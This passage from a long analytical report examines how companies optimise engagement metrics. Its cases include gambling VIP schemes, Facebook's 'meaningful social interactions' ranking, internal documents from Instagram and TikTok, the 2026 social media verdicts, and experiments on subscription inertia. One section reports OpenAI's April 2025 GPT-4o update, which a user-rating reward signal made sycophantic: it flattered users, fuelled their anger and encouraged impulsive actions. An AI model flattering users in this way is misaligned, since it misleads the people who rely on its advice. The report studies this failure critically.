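- look for evidence of harm or vulnerability;
- confirm the customer's identity, occupation and source of funds.

Operators also had to keep checking VIPs for signs of harm and make a named senior executive accountable for the scheme. VIP membership had already fallen by 70% since the Commission challenged the industry to improve in 2019. The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, attributed the fall to its own code of conduct.

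A later report, Gambling Commission's *High Value Customer and VIP Scheme Monitoring*, compares membership before and after the new rules.

| | Before the rules | After the rules, 2021 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators with data | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| VIP customers | 42,349 | 1,711 | 1,616 |
| Average per scheme | 1,925 | 95 | 90 |
| Median scheme | 166 | 35.5 | 66 |
| Largest scheme | 22,000 | 529 | 333 |

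The total fell by 96%, although the groups of operators differ and one scheme accounted for about half of the original members. Without the largest scheme in each of the first two columns, the average still fell by about 93%, from 969 to 70. By 2025, the schemes brought in an average of about 3% of operators' gambling revenue, according to SBC News' *UKGC hails deep impact of VIP rules but warns of land-based liabilities* (2025). The share often exceeded 10% in physical casinos, where many high-end customers are wealthy people from overseas.

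A fall in membership does not necessarily mean a fall in harm, because someone removed from a scheme might gamble less, carry on without the gifts or move to another operator. The law firm Wiggin explains that the rules cover personalised incentives linked to high spending or frequent play, but not ad hoc bonus offers made to large numbers of customers.

The Commission found fewer enforcement cases involving VIPs and no sign of widespread complaints, which is encouraging. But it acknowledged that it could not monitor whether scheme members were being harmed. It also relied largely on operators' descriptions of their own controls, and said that staff incentives and commercial conflicts of interest might need further monitoring. The number of scheme members is the regulator's own proxy metric, and a company could improve that number by removing the VIP label from a customer who keeps losing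 money.

### Using the same data to detect harm

The New Statesman reported in 2021 that the industry has long argued online gambling can be safer than a betting shop, because operators can track behaviour and notice when someone is developing a problem. This is plausible, since much of the data that makes a customer look valuable can also be a sign of a gambling problem.

| Behaviour | What a marketing team may see | What a safety team may see |
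|---|---|---|
| Deposits rise quickly | A customer growing in value | Loss of control |
| Unusually heavy play on one game | A reason to improve offers | Compulsive play |
| A heavy gambler stops | Someone to win back | Someone trying to quit |
| The customer opens every email | Good response to marketing | Difficulty resisting offers |

None of these signs is conclusive, so a harm-detection model has to combine them. It is harder to train than a value model because revenue appears in the company's accounts within days, while harm often goes unrecorded unless the customer complains, asks to be barred or admits to a problem. A model trained on those events will treat customers who were harmed but did none of these things as examples of safe gambling.

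Problem gambling is also rare enough that a model for detecting it can raise many false alarms. Suppose a model catches 80% of problem gamblers and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 ordinary customers, of whom 1% have a problem, it flags 80 correctly and 990 wrongly, so about 7% of its warnings are right. Among 1,000 VIPs, of whom 8% have a problem, it flags 64 correctly and 92 wrongly, so about 41% are right. The warnings are therefore most reliable for VIPs, whose accounts are the most expensive for the company to restrict.

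False alarms matter less if the response is mild. Closing 92 accounts by mistake would anger many customers, whereas 92 people mistakenly left off a mailing list would only miss some offers. A company can therefore reasonably stop marketing to a customer at a much lower level of risk than it would need to close the account, which makes Sky Betting's high threshold harder to defend.

Little public evidence shows how accurate operators' real systems are or how often staff act on a warning. RTM's case shows that one safeguard missed one man over a long period, but not how many other customers it missed or protected. The Commission's enforcement cases are not a random sample either. Measuring a detector's misses would require independently assessing customers it had not flagged, and the regulator has no method for doing this even among VIPs.

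Sky Betting says its controls have improved. In response to the 2025 ruling, it told Bailiwick Express that it had made "significant changes" over the previous six years. Collins Rice also acknowledged that the industry's practices had developed. Sky Betting's parent company, Flutter, has said that Sky Bet uses outside companies to steer social media advertisements away from vulnerable people, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO probes Sky Bet as odds lower on sector data abuse*. That would be a good use of the technology, but the company's own descriptions include no results.

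### Seeking vulnerable people, or finding them by seeking profit

Campaigners have accused gambling companies of using data to target vulnerable people. *Digital Profiling in the Online Gambling Industry* (Christl, 2022), a report commissioned by the campaign group Clean Up Gambling, found that customer profiles included signs of vulnerability and addiction that companies could use for targeting. This finding does not show that any company did so. The UK's data protection regulator reprimanded Sky Betting in September 2024 for sharing data with advertising companies without consent, but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

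The public evidence better supports the explanation that Sky Betting looked for people who would spend a lot, some of whom did so because they had lost control. RTM's label was "high-value", and nothing in the Court of Appeal's ruling suggests that a model had selected him for being addicted.

An auditor could test this by comparing the offers sent to customers with the same predicted value. If those who showed signs of harm received no more offers than the rest, their vulnerability would have affected the offers only through their spending. If they received more, the system would be targeting vulnerable people, whether or not anyone intended it to.

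A model that predicts who will respond to an offer may give high scores to people who struggle to resist one, even if its data has no field for addiction. The High Court described RTM as "highly available to, and responsive to, marketing, including while playing", and thought he might even have craved it. An uplift model, which selects customers whose behaviour an offer would change, could therefore rank a compulsive gambler above an equally heavy spender who ignores marketing emails. The public record doesn't show whether Sky Betting used an uplift model.

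The distinction matters for judging intent, but it makes little difference to the person receiving the emails. It is also a weaker excuse once a company knows about the overlap. Nigel Eccles, a former chief executive of the betting company FanDuel, told the New York Times that it is "a serious problem" when a company uses data in a way it knows, or should know, is harmful. Sky Betting's witnesses accepted at trial that high-value customers might be at greatest risk, though that doesn't establish when its managers first understood this.

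## Company documents on engagement: social feeds and ChatGPT

In the gambling cases, models helped decide whom to contact, and people wrote the offers. Models have a larger role in social feeds and chatbots, where they determine what each person reads or watches, but people still choose which metric the models should raise. Leaked files, lawsuits and OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update describe how companies made that choice and what they did when employees reported problems.

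### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Late in 2017, Facebook users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. That December, the company quickly planned a new metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), according to Metz, who wrote about the internal documents for CNN. Early in 2018, it reorganized its News Feed ranking around MSI. According to Gizmodo, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said publicly that the aim was to put personal connections ahead of viral videos and news, for the sake of users' "happiness and health". He also predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook as a result.

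The public and internal reasons are compatible. Facebook seems to have accepted less passive viewing in the hope of more conversation, which might please users and also reverse the decline in activity. But MSI counted actions, so it could measure how much people interacted but not whether the interactions meant anything to them.

The formula gave each action a number of points and adjusted the total for the relationship between the people involved. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* and *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, both based on leaked documents, give these values:

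| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 from 2017; 0 to 2 by September 2020 |
| Reshare | 5 in January 2018 |
| Text comment | 15 to 30 in January 2018, depending partly on length |

According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook gave emoji reactions more points than likes because it took them as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression. At first, all the reactions counted equally, so an angry face was worth as much as a heart.

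The angry face attracted most of the publicity, but comments may have mattered more. In an invented example, a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For a divisive news story, the chances are 5% for a like, 4% for an angry reaction and 4% for a comment. If a like earns 1 point, an angry reaction 5 and a comment 30, the photo scores 0.50 and the news story 1.45. Cutting the angry reaction to zero points lowers the story's score to 1.25, but it still ranks first because people argue about it in the comments. The published values took account of a comment's length but not its tone.

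### What Facebook's staff and publishers noticed

Early on, one Facebook employee wrote that favoring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to an extract from the Post's report in Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*. This correlation shows that the formula gave extra points to posts that were worse on average, but not how much more often people saw them as a result.

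Publishers noticed a change too. In 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about which of his company's posts were succeeding. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that one hit had set people arguing about race, while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content". As the Journal pointed out, he had a commercial interest in the ranking. BuzzFeed was also free not to publish such posts.

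Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* describes a 2019 internal report in which political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India made a similar complaint. They told Facebook's researchers that the change had "forced them to skew negative" to get a response. Parties attacked each other long before Facebook existed, so the algorithm may have been an excuse. The agreement between publishers and parties is stronger evidence, because the two groups had little else in common and described the same incentive.

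In remarks republished by Canal Meio, Facebook spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had tested several versions of the ranking system before launch and done significant research. Such tests can measure how users respond to existing posts, but they are much less able to show how publishers will change their posts once the whole platform rewards comments. People in both test groups see posts from the same publishers, who have no reason to adapt to a small trial. A ranking change can therefore do well in an A/B test and still lead publishers to produce worse posts after launch.

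### The corrections Facebook accepted and refused

Part of the formula rewarded posts that seemed likely to spread through long chains of reshares. In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced this reward for posts about politics and health. That April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed going further.

Zuckerberg resisted the idea. According to the Journal, Stepanov wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but didn't think the company could apply it broadly. She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Guardrail metrics usually protect users from attempts to raise engagement. Facebook was in effect using MSI, a measure of engagement, as a guardrail on an attempt to reduce misinformation.

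Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight in news feed ranking in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. The Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence. The cut had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. If that result is right, Facebook had for more than three years accepted a harm that brought it no measurable benefit. Managers who assume that a safety change will reduce engagement may never test whether it does.

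Removing the angry reaction was easy to accept because it didn't reduce engagement, so it doesn't show what Facebook would have done if the change had reduced total comments by, say, 2%. The April decision is better evidence, because Zuckerberg's condition was that MSI must not materially fall. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it would expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

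### Instagram's targets for teenagers

Lawsuits by US states have revealed similar documents about Instagram, which belongs to Facebook's parent company, Meta. A complaint that 33 states filed in 2023 cites a December 2015 email in which Zuckerberg listed a goal of increasing time spent by 12% over three years.

Instagram's top data scientist has since told a Tennessee jury that Meta wanted to increase the number of "sessions" by teenagers, not their time in the app. He acknowledged that their time had also been rising, Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told* reports.

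The number of sessions is a better proxy than time spent in one respect, since people deliberate more about starting a visit than about prolonging one, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The advantage shrinks if a phone notification prompts the visit. More sessions can also mean more total time, even if each one is shorter. A teenager who goes from six 10-minute visits a day to nine 8-minute visits spends 72 minutes a day in the app instead of 60.

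Instagram had a dispute similar to Amazon's over clearer sign-up pages. In a brief that became public in November 2025, school districts and other plaintiffs alleged that Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 making all teenagers' accounts private by default, which would make it harder for adult strangers to contact them. The company's growth team then estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. Instagram made new accounts private for users under 16 in 2021 and went further with Teen Accounts in 2024.

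Meta replied that the brief relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". The delay could have had other causes, such as the difficulty of knowing users' ages. But if the estimate is genuine, the growth team could give managers a figure for what the company would lose from a safer default, while a comparable figure for the benefit to teenagers was much harder to produce.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August 2026 that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their well-being. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record in the same trial (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm told the Tennessee jury that protecting children also protects profits, according to Law360's *Instagram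 Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. The claim is plausible over many years, since parents can take phones away and legislators can restrict apps. An A/B test that ends after three months would miss most of that benefit.

### How TikTok judged its time limit

Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok in October 2024 and blacked out the company's internal material, but by mistake the hidden text could still be copied and read. Reporters at Kentucky Public Radio discovered this, and NPR published an account of the material.

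One passage concerned a tool that prompts teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day, though they can enter a passcode and continue. According to the complaint, TikTok's test found that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. If every teenager had stopped at the limit, the average would have fallen by at least 48.5 minutes, so the actual drop was about 3% of that. The tool may have had a larger effect on a few heavy users, but the published passages contain no mention of one.

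The complaint alleges that TikTok planned to judge its time-limit tool by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. By that measure, the tool could succeed even if it barely reduced the time people spent on the app. The complaint quotes a project manager as saying, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." An executive reportedly said that another feature, videos encouraging users to take a break, made a good talking point with policymakers but wasn't altogether effective.

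TikTok said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". Some passages do need careful reading. According to the state, TikTok's research found that people formed a habit after watching 260 videos. The state's lawyers added that a user would then probably become addicted, but a habit is different from an addiction, and many harmless products are habit-forming. The project manager may also have meant only that the tool should offer a choice instead of enforcing a limit.

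The test result is stronger evidence than a striking sentence from an email, because it doesn't depend on what an employee meant. TikTok could rebut it by publishing the whole test, including the effect on its heaviest users.

### The California verdict

In March 2026, two juries ruled against social media companies within two days. In the California case, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley, who had used social media compulsively as a small child, argued that the design of Instagram and YouTube had contributed to her depression and anxiety. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days (Ortutay, Associated Press, March 25, 2026).

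The jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube were negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. It also found that the companies had failed to warn users of the danger, according to Good Morning America's *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages* (2026). The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owed $4.2 million of the total and YouTube $1.8 million. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) calls the verdict the first of its kind.

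In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports.

Lawyers had chosen Kaley's case as a bellwether, an early trial that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. The next cases ended without a verdict. A Florida teenager settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his case against Meta days before the trial (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). Another trial was due to start in Los Angeles in November, but Meta settled during jury selection and Snap settled two days before opening statements (Kitson, 2026, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*). Kaley's verdict is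 therefore the only guide to how California juries see these claims, and an appeal court could still reverse it.

### The New Mexico verdict

In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury ordered the company on March 24 to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram to the public and exposing young users to sexual exploitation and harm to their mental health. The state sued under its consumer protection law (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026), whereas Kaley had to prove that the companies had harmed one particular person.

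The second phase ended on August 6, when Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, for a total of $942 million. He also ordered changes to reduce addictive features, verify ages better and limit the hours that people under 17 can spend on the platforms. AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that Meta planned to appeal. The total is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, so the company may care more about the limit on hours, which restricts the time on its platforms that Meta has tried to increase.

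In a New Mexico case about different conduct, another judge ordered Meta on October 21 to pay a much larger sum, $25 billion, for misleading Facebook users about subjects such as their privacy, misinformation and hate speech. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that a jury had counted 43,899,720 violations, each with a penalty of up to $5,000. The total would have been about $219 billion, but the judge reduced it. These sums depend heavily on how a court counts violations.

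Meta also settled with 47 states on August 26 for about $17 billion, roughly a month of its 2025 revenue. The deal ended a federal trial in California before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Hall (2026) reports in *Internal Meta documents were at the center* that company documents played a central part in Tennessee's separate case. That case also settled, so jurors in the two trials never decided what the documents proved.

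### The dispute over causation

In response to the California verdict, Meta said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google said that YouTube was a streaming platform, not a social media site. Newsday (2026) reported both statements.

Meta's point is a good objection to the claim that Instagram explains why teenagers in general have become more depressed. It is a weaker defense in Kaley's case, because the jury had to decide only whether each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, and a person's depression can have several substantial causes. A correct verdict about Kaley would also be little evidence about the average teenager, because her lawyers had no reason to choose a typical user. Randomized studies of feeds can estimate average effects better than any lawsuit can, but they may miss severe harm to a few people.

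The companies and their critics also disagree about the word "addiction". A Meta safety executive told the Tennessee jury that she couldn't rule out that people became addicted to Instagram, but believed the evidence so far identified only "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. The distinction matters to a doctor choosing a treatment but matters less in judging the metric, because someone who tries to use the app less and fails adds to engagement whichever term applies.

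Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) accepts that Meta put growth metrics ahead of users' safety, but opposes the verdicts. It argues that courts can't cleanly separate a platform's design from the posts it carries, and US law largely protects companies from liability for those posts. Endless scrolling doesn't hold people's attention if the posts are dull. This argument is persuasive about scrolling and autoplay, which work the same way whatever the content. A ranking system is harder to classify because its design consists largely of choosing the posts.

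We also can't tell from the verdicts how much of the harm came from the learned model and how much from the features around it. Kaley's lawyers attacked the whole product, including features people designed, and the jury didn't have to decide what share of the harm was due to the ranking of posts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it gave users pleasing answers instead of honest ones. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

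OpenAI has explained the cause in unusual detail. Willison (2025), a programmer who had called the company's first statement thin, compared the second to a good report on a system outage. To make an update, OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals are based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

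The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An extra signal can have this effect even if the old one remains. Suppose a user shows the model a bad business plan. The primary signal gives an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the new signal, which predicts users' ratings, gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the two signals' weights add up to 1, the honest response wins as long as the new signal's weight is below a third. At a weight of 0.3, the honest response totals 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. At 0.4, the totals are 0.68 and 0.72, and training starts to favor flattery. OpenAI hasn't published its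 real weights, but the example suggests why a modest change can reverse a model's behavior.

User ratings are also immediate. Someone may give flattering advice a thumbs-up within seconds and learn only months later that following it was a mistake. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

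### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

OpenAI checked the update before launch, but none of its formal tests measured sycophancy. The tests it did run looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the testers' instructions focused on tone and style and didn't explicitly mention sycophancy.

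Managers had to choose between the testers' impression and the favorable numbers. They chose the numbers, a decision OpenAI later described as wrong. If flattery makes people rate a chatbot more highly, an A/B test of whether users like it will count flattery as an improvement. The new reward signal had the same weakness, so the test was unlikely to reveal the problem the signal had caused.

Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times in November 2025 that people in the A/B test had also been more likely to return to the new version each day, and that this helped persuade OpenAI to release it. The staff responsible for the model's behavior had found the new version too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

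By OpenAI's account, the model was trained on ratings, and this made it more flattering. Managers then decided to launch it partly because of return visits. The role of return visits in that decision doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model to bring people back. The distinction between optimization by a learning process and optimization by people therefore applies within a single product.

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was useful. People often do return for that reason, but they may also return because ChatGPT always agrees with them, and a count of visits doesn't show which reason applies.

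### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would now treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for testers' impressions, and an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before a release. It also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would change its training and standing instructions to steer the model away from flattery.

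These measures address the failure fairly directly. Their value depends on how OpenAI responds when a tester's doubts would delay a popular product, and outsiders can't observe that. The Times reported that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That target gives managers a reason to discount the kind of doubts they overruled in April, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI made the model flattering again.

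When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some of those who protested probably valued the model for good reasons, and others may have missed being flattered, but their loyalty to it isn't enough to tell the two groups apart.

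In November 2025, seven lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, and blamed the model for suicides and delusions. The lawsuits concern the model as a whole. An update that lasted a few days can't explain harm that developed over months, but it shows that OpenAI had reason to know about the risk by the end of April 2025.

### Who saw the warning, and which number decided

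Employees noticed a problem in each of these companies, but the decision belonged to people who were looking at a different number.

| | Facebook's ranking | TikTok's time limit | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the problem | Data scientists and other staff | Staff who tested the tool | Some expert testers |
| Who could act | Zuckerberg and senior managers | Product managers | Managers who approved launches |
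| What decided | MSI | Public trust, allegedly | User approval and, reportedly, return visits |
| What happened next | Partial changes from 2020 | No known revision of the tool after the test | Withdrawal began within three days |

OpenAI corrected its mistake far sooner than Facebook did, partly because its users could see it. Thousands of people who received absurd praise for bad ideas posted screenshots. A Facebook user who saw an angry political post couldn't tell whether the formula had promoted it or a friend had just shared it. The effect was visible only in data about many users, which Facebook held. A chatbot that flattered people a little less obviously might have gone unnoticed for as long as the effect of the angry reaction did.

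The episodes also suggest that better measurement helps only if the company is willing to act on it when it conflicts with the main metric. OpenAI's testers had only their impressions to weigh against the A/B results, so a good test for sycophancy might have changed the decision. Facebook's researchers did have data on misinformation in 2020, but Zuckerberg still made the broader correction conditional on its effect on MSI.

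## Experiments on friction, inertia, retention offers and feeds

Amazon, Uber and OpenAI all tested designs on their own customers, but the public has seen only fragments of the results. Outside researchers have published experiments on similar designs, with the sample sizes and comparison groups that the court files mostly lack. Nearly all of these experiments assigned people to versions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from who was in them, and researchers can measure how much a page, a contract term or a ranking system changes what people do.

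### How far a sign-up page can push people

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered nearly 2,000 American adults a plan to protect them from identity theft. One group could simply accept or decline. Another saw a mild dark pattern, in which the page recommended accepting and put the option to refuse behind a further screen. A third group also had to go through several screens of information before refusing. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake. Nobody paid, and the researchers explained the deception at the end.

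The CPPA (2022), California's privacy regulator, published these results from a presentation by Strahilevitz:

| Version of the page | Accepted, among people who finished | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

The gap between the last two columns implies that about one person in eight abandoned the aggressive version. Even if all of them would have refused, that version more than tripled acceptance of the same plan.

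The aggressive version produced a strong backlash, but the mild one did not, even though it more than doubled acceptance. A company that monitored complaints would therefore have had little warning about the mild version. Less educated participants were especially susceptible to it.

Each version combined several tricks, so these figures can't show which mattered most. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were particularly effective. Both experiments tested whether people would accept an offer, not whether they would leave a service. Nobody received a bill, so the experiments also can't show how many people would have noticed the charge and cancelled.

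### What happens when a payment card expires

Subscriptions normally continue until the customer cancels, but when a payment card expires or goes missing, its owner typically has to give each service the new details or the subscription ends. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used these card replacements to estimate how much companies earn from people who would cancel if they thought about it. The new cards weren't assigned at random, but an expiry date has little to do with how much someone likes a streaming service, so the comparison is close to an experiment.

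One study followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large US services, which are unnamed under an agreement with the data provider. Retention fell by about 8 percentage points a month in the two months around a card replacement, compared with 2 points in other months.

Some people may have moved the subscription to a different card instead of cancelling. Einav and colleagues checked for a general shift in spending and found that gas and grocery purchases on the account recovered completely after the replacement, so switching cards probably explains little of the drop.

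To express the drop in money, they modeled subscribers who reconsider their subscription only in some months. The estimated chance of doing so in a given month averaged 18% across the ten services, which means once every five or six months. The model then compares the revenue from these subscribers with what they would pay if they reconsidered every month. Inertia raised revenue by 87% on average, with large differences between services:

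| Service | Average months subscribed | Average months if people reconsidered monthly | Extra revenue from inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% |
| A | 37.0 | 13.7 | 110% |
| B | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% |

The months in the table exclude subscribers who would never cancel. At a service with the average effect, about 47% of revenue would come from people who would already have cancelled if they had reconsidered every month, yet the service's retention could still look excellent.

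In a second model, subscribers think about the subscription every month but dislike the effort of changing anything. This model fits the data about as well for half of the services and puts the average revenue gain at 120%. If it is right, some of the people who left when their card changed still valued the service but didn't bother to enter the new number. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more, but they call the evidence circumstantial.

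Inertia was greater among the 1.4% of customers who had taken a cash advance on their card. Cash advances are an expensive way to borrow, and the researchers treat taking one as a sign of low financial sophistication. Some of these customers may also be short of money, so the people who pay longest for unwanted services may be among those least able to afford them.

The 87% comes from a simulation of ten years of payments, and it depends on simplifying assumptions. One is that people who cancel never return, which probably makes the estimate too high, because about 20% of those who left came back within the 25 months of data. The model also takes the initial subscribers as given, so it leaves out anyone who refused to join because the subscription would renew automatically.

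### Readers who avoided automatic renewal

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, looked for those missing people at a large European newspaper. Between May and August 2018, the newspaper randomly assigned one of several trial offers to each of nearly 1.4 million readers who reached its paywall. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, while others ended unless the reader chose to continue. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were free or cost €0.99. Afterwards, everyone faced the same prices, which rose to €34.99 a month.

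Readers were 35% less likely to take out any subscription during the trial period if the offer renewed automatically. For several months after the trial, inertia more than made up for this, and readers in the automatic-renewal groups spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed. The advantage disappeared after about a year, and 23% fewer people in these groups subscribed at any point in the study.

More than half of the people who were still subscribed, and paying, after an automatically renewing trial didn't visit the site in the next two weeks. As a group, the automatically renewed subscribers viewed 62% fewer pages than people who had actively chosen to continue.

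Miller and colleagues estimate that someone who wants to cancel has an 85% chance of failing to do so in any given month. At that rate, about 38% of unwilling subscribers would still be paying after six months. The estimates also suggest that about 46% of consumers were prone to inertia, but that only about 8% of those failed to anticipate it. The exact split is uncertain because people in the model are either fully aware of their inertia or completely unaware of it.

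A company could easily draw the opposite conclusion from its own records, because people who took an automatically renewing trial were many times more likely to become paying subscribers than people who took a trial that ended by itself. This comparison leaves out readers who turned down the renewing offer, and those who let the other kind of trial end and later subscribed through a different contract.

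The newspaper earned little from trapping readers with automatic renewal, which brought in about 2.5 cents more for each reader who saw an offer, against average revenue of roughly 29 cents. The difference was statistically significant at first but not by month 16. A three-month A/B test would have shown a clear gain and ended before the drawbacks appeared.

If inertia raises revenue per subscriber by 87%, the average Einav and colleagues found, automatic renewal could drive away almost half of a company's subscribers before its revenue fell. The newspaper lost only 23%, but not all of them were casual readers. Judging by how much people had read before seeing an offer, automatic renewal seems to have driven away some who would have become loyal subscribers at full price. Miller and colleagues call this lasting reluctance to subscribe "spite". They found that charging €0.99 for the trial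 reduced sign-ups only briefly.

These results come from one newspaper that told readers the renewal terms before they signed up and let them keep reading some articles for free. Only about 0.45% of readers held a subscription at any point, so the percentages describe changes in a small group. Cancellation methods, which included phone, email and letter, were the same for everyone, so the experiment measures the effect of the renewal term and not of making cancellation harder.

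### When a retention call makes customers leave

A company can also damage its own retention by trying to improve it. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes an experiment in which a South American mobile operator phoned 54,089 customers and recommended a plan with a higher monthly fee. Based on their past use, the plan would have lowered their total bill. Customers who accepted within a month also got $15 of extra credit in each of the next three months. A control group of 10,058 similar customers got no call.

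Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers the operator had phoned left, compared with 6.4% of the control group. The calls therefore drove away about 1,950 people, more than twice the 828 who accepted the offer.

People who accept an offer from their phone company are probably more inclined to stay in the first place, so an analyst who looked only at those 828, of whom just 5.9% left, would have wrongly called the campaign a success. Any company that judges a discount in its cancellation flow by what happens to the customers who take it can make the same mistake.

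Ascarza and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra departures. The call may have made customers realize how easy it was to switch. Even among those who turned down the offer, 8.2% switched to another of the operator's plans within three months, compared with 6.5% of the control group. The call also drew attention to customers' past spending. The call raised churn by 4.8 percentage points among people whose spending varied a lot from month to month and by 2.7 points among the rest.

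The operator couldn't see where departing customers went, so the study doesn't show whether they were better off. Many had reason to shop around, since on average they had been using about $76 more credit a month than their plans included. If some found a cheaper deal elsewhere, the campaign helped them. Useful information lowered retention, much as clearer sign-up pages lowered the number of Prime members.

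### Why high risk is a poor guide to whom to contact

The operator called everyone in the treatment group, but using a churn model to choose whom to call wouldn't necessarily have prevented the damage. In an invented example, a company is deciding which of its 4,000 customers, in four groups of 1,000, should get a message with a small discount.

| Group | Leave without the message | Leave with the message | Customers kept by sending it |
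|---|---|---|---|
| Already decided to leave | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Forgot they were paying | 400 | 550 | −150 |
| Comparing prices | 200 | 80 | +120 |
| Content | 30 | 30 | 0 |

A good churn model would give the highest risk scores to people who have decided to leave and people who have forgotten they are paying. If the company sends 2,000 messages to these two groups, it loses 150 customers it would otherwise have kept. An uplift model would select only the people comparing prices, which would keep 120 more customers with half as many messages.

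*Uplift Regression* (2019) calls people like the price comparers "persuadables" and uses "do not disturb" for those whom a campaign makes less likely to do what the company wants. In this example, the "do not disturb" customers are the ones a reminder would help most. Better targeting would correct the company's mistake of contacting them, but they would keep paying for something they had forgotten.

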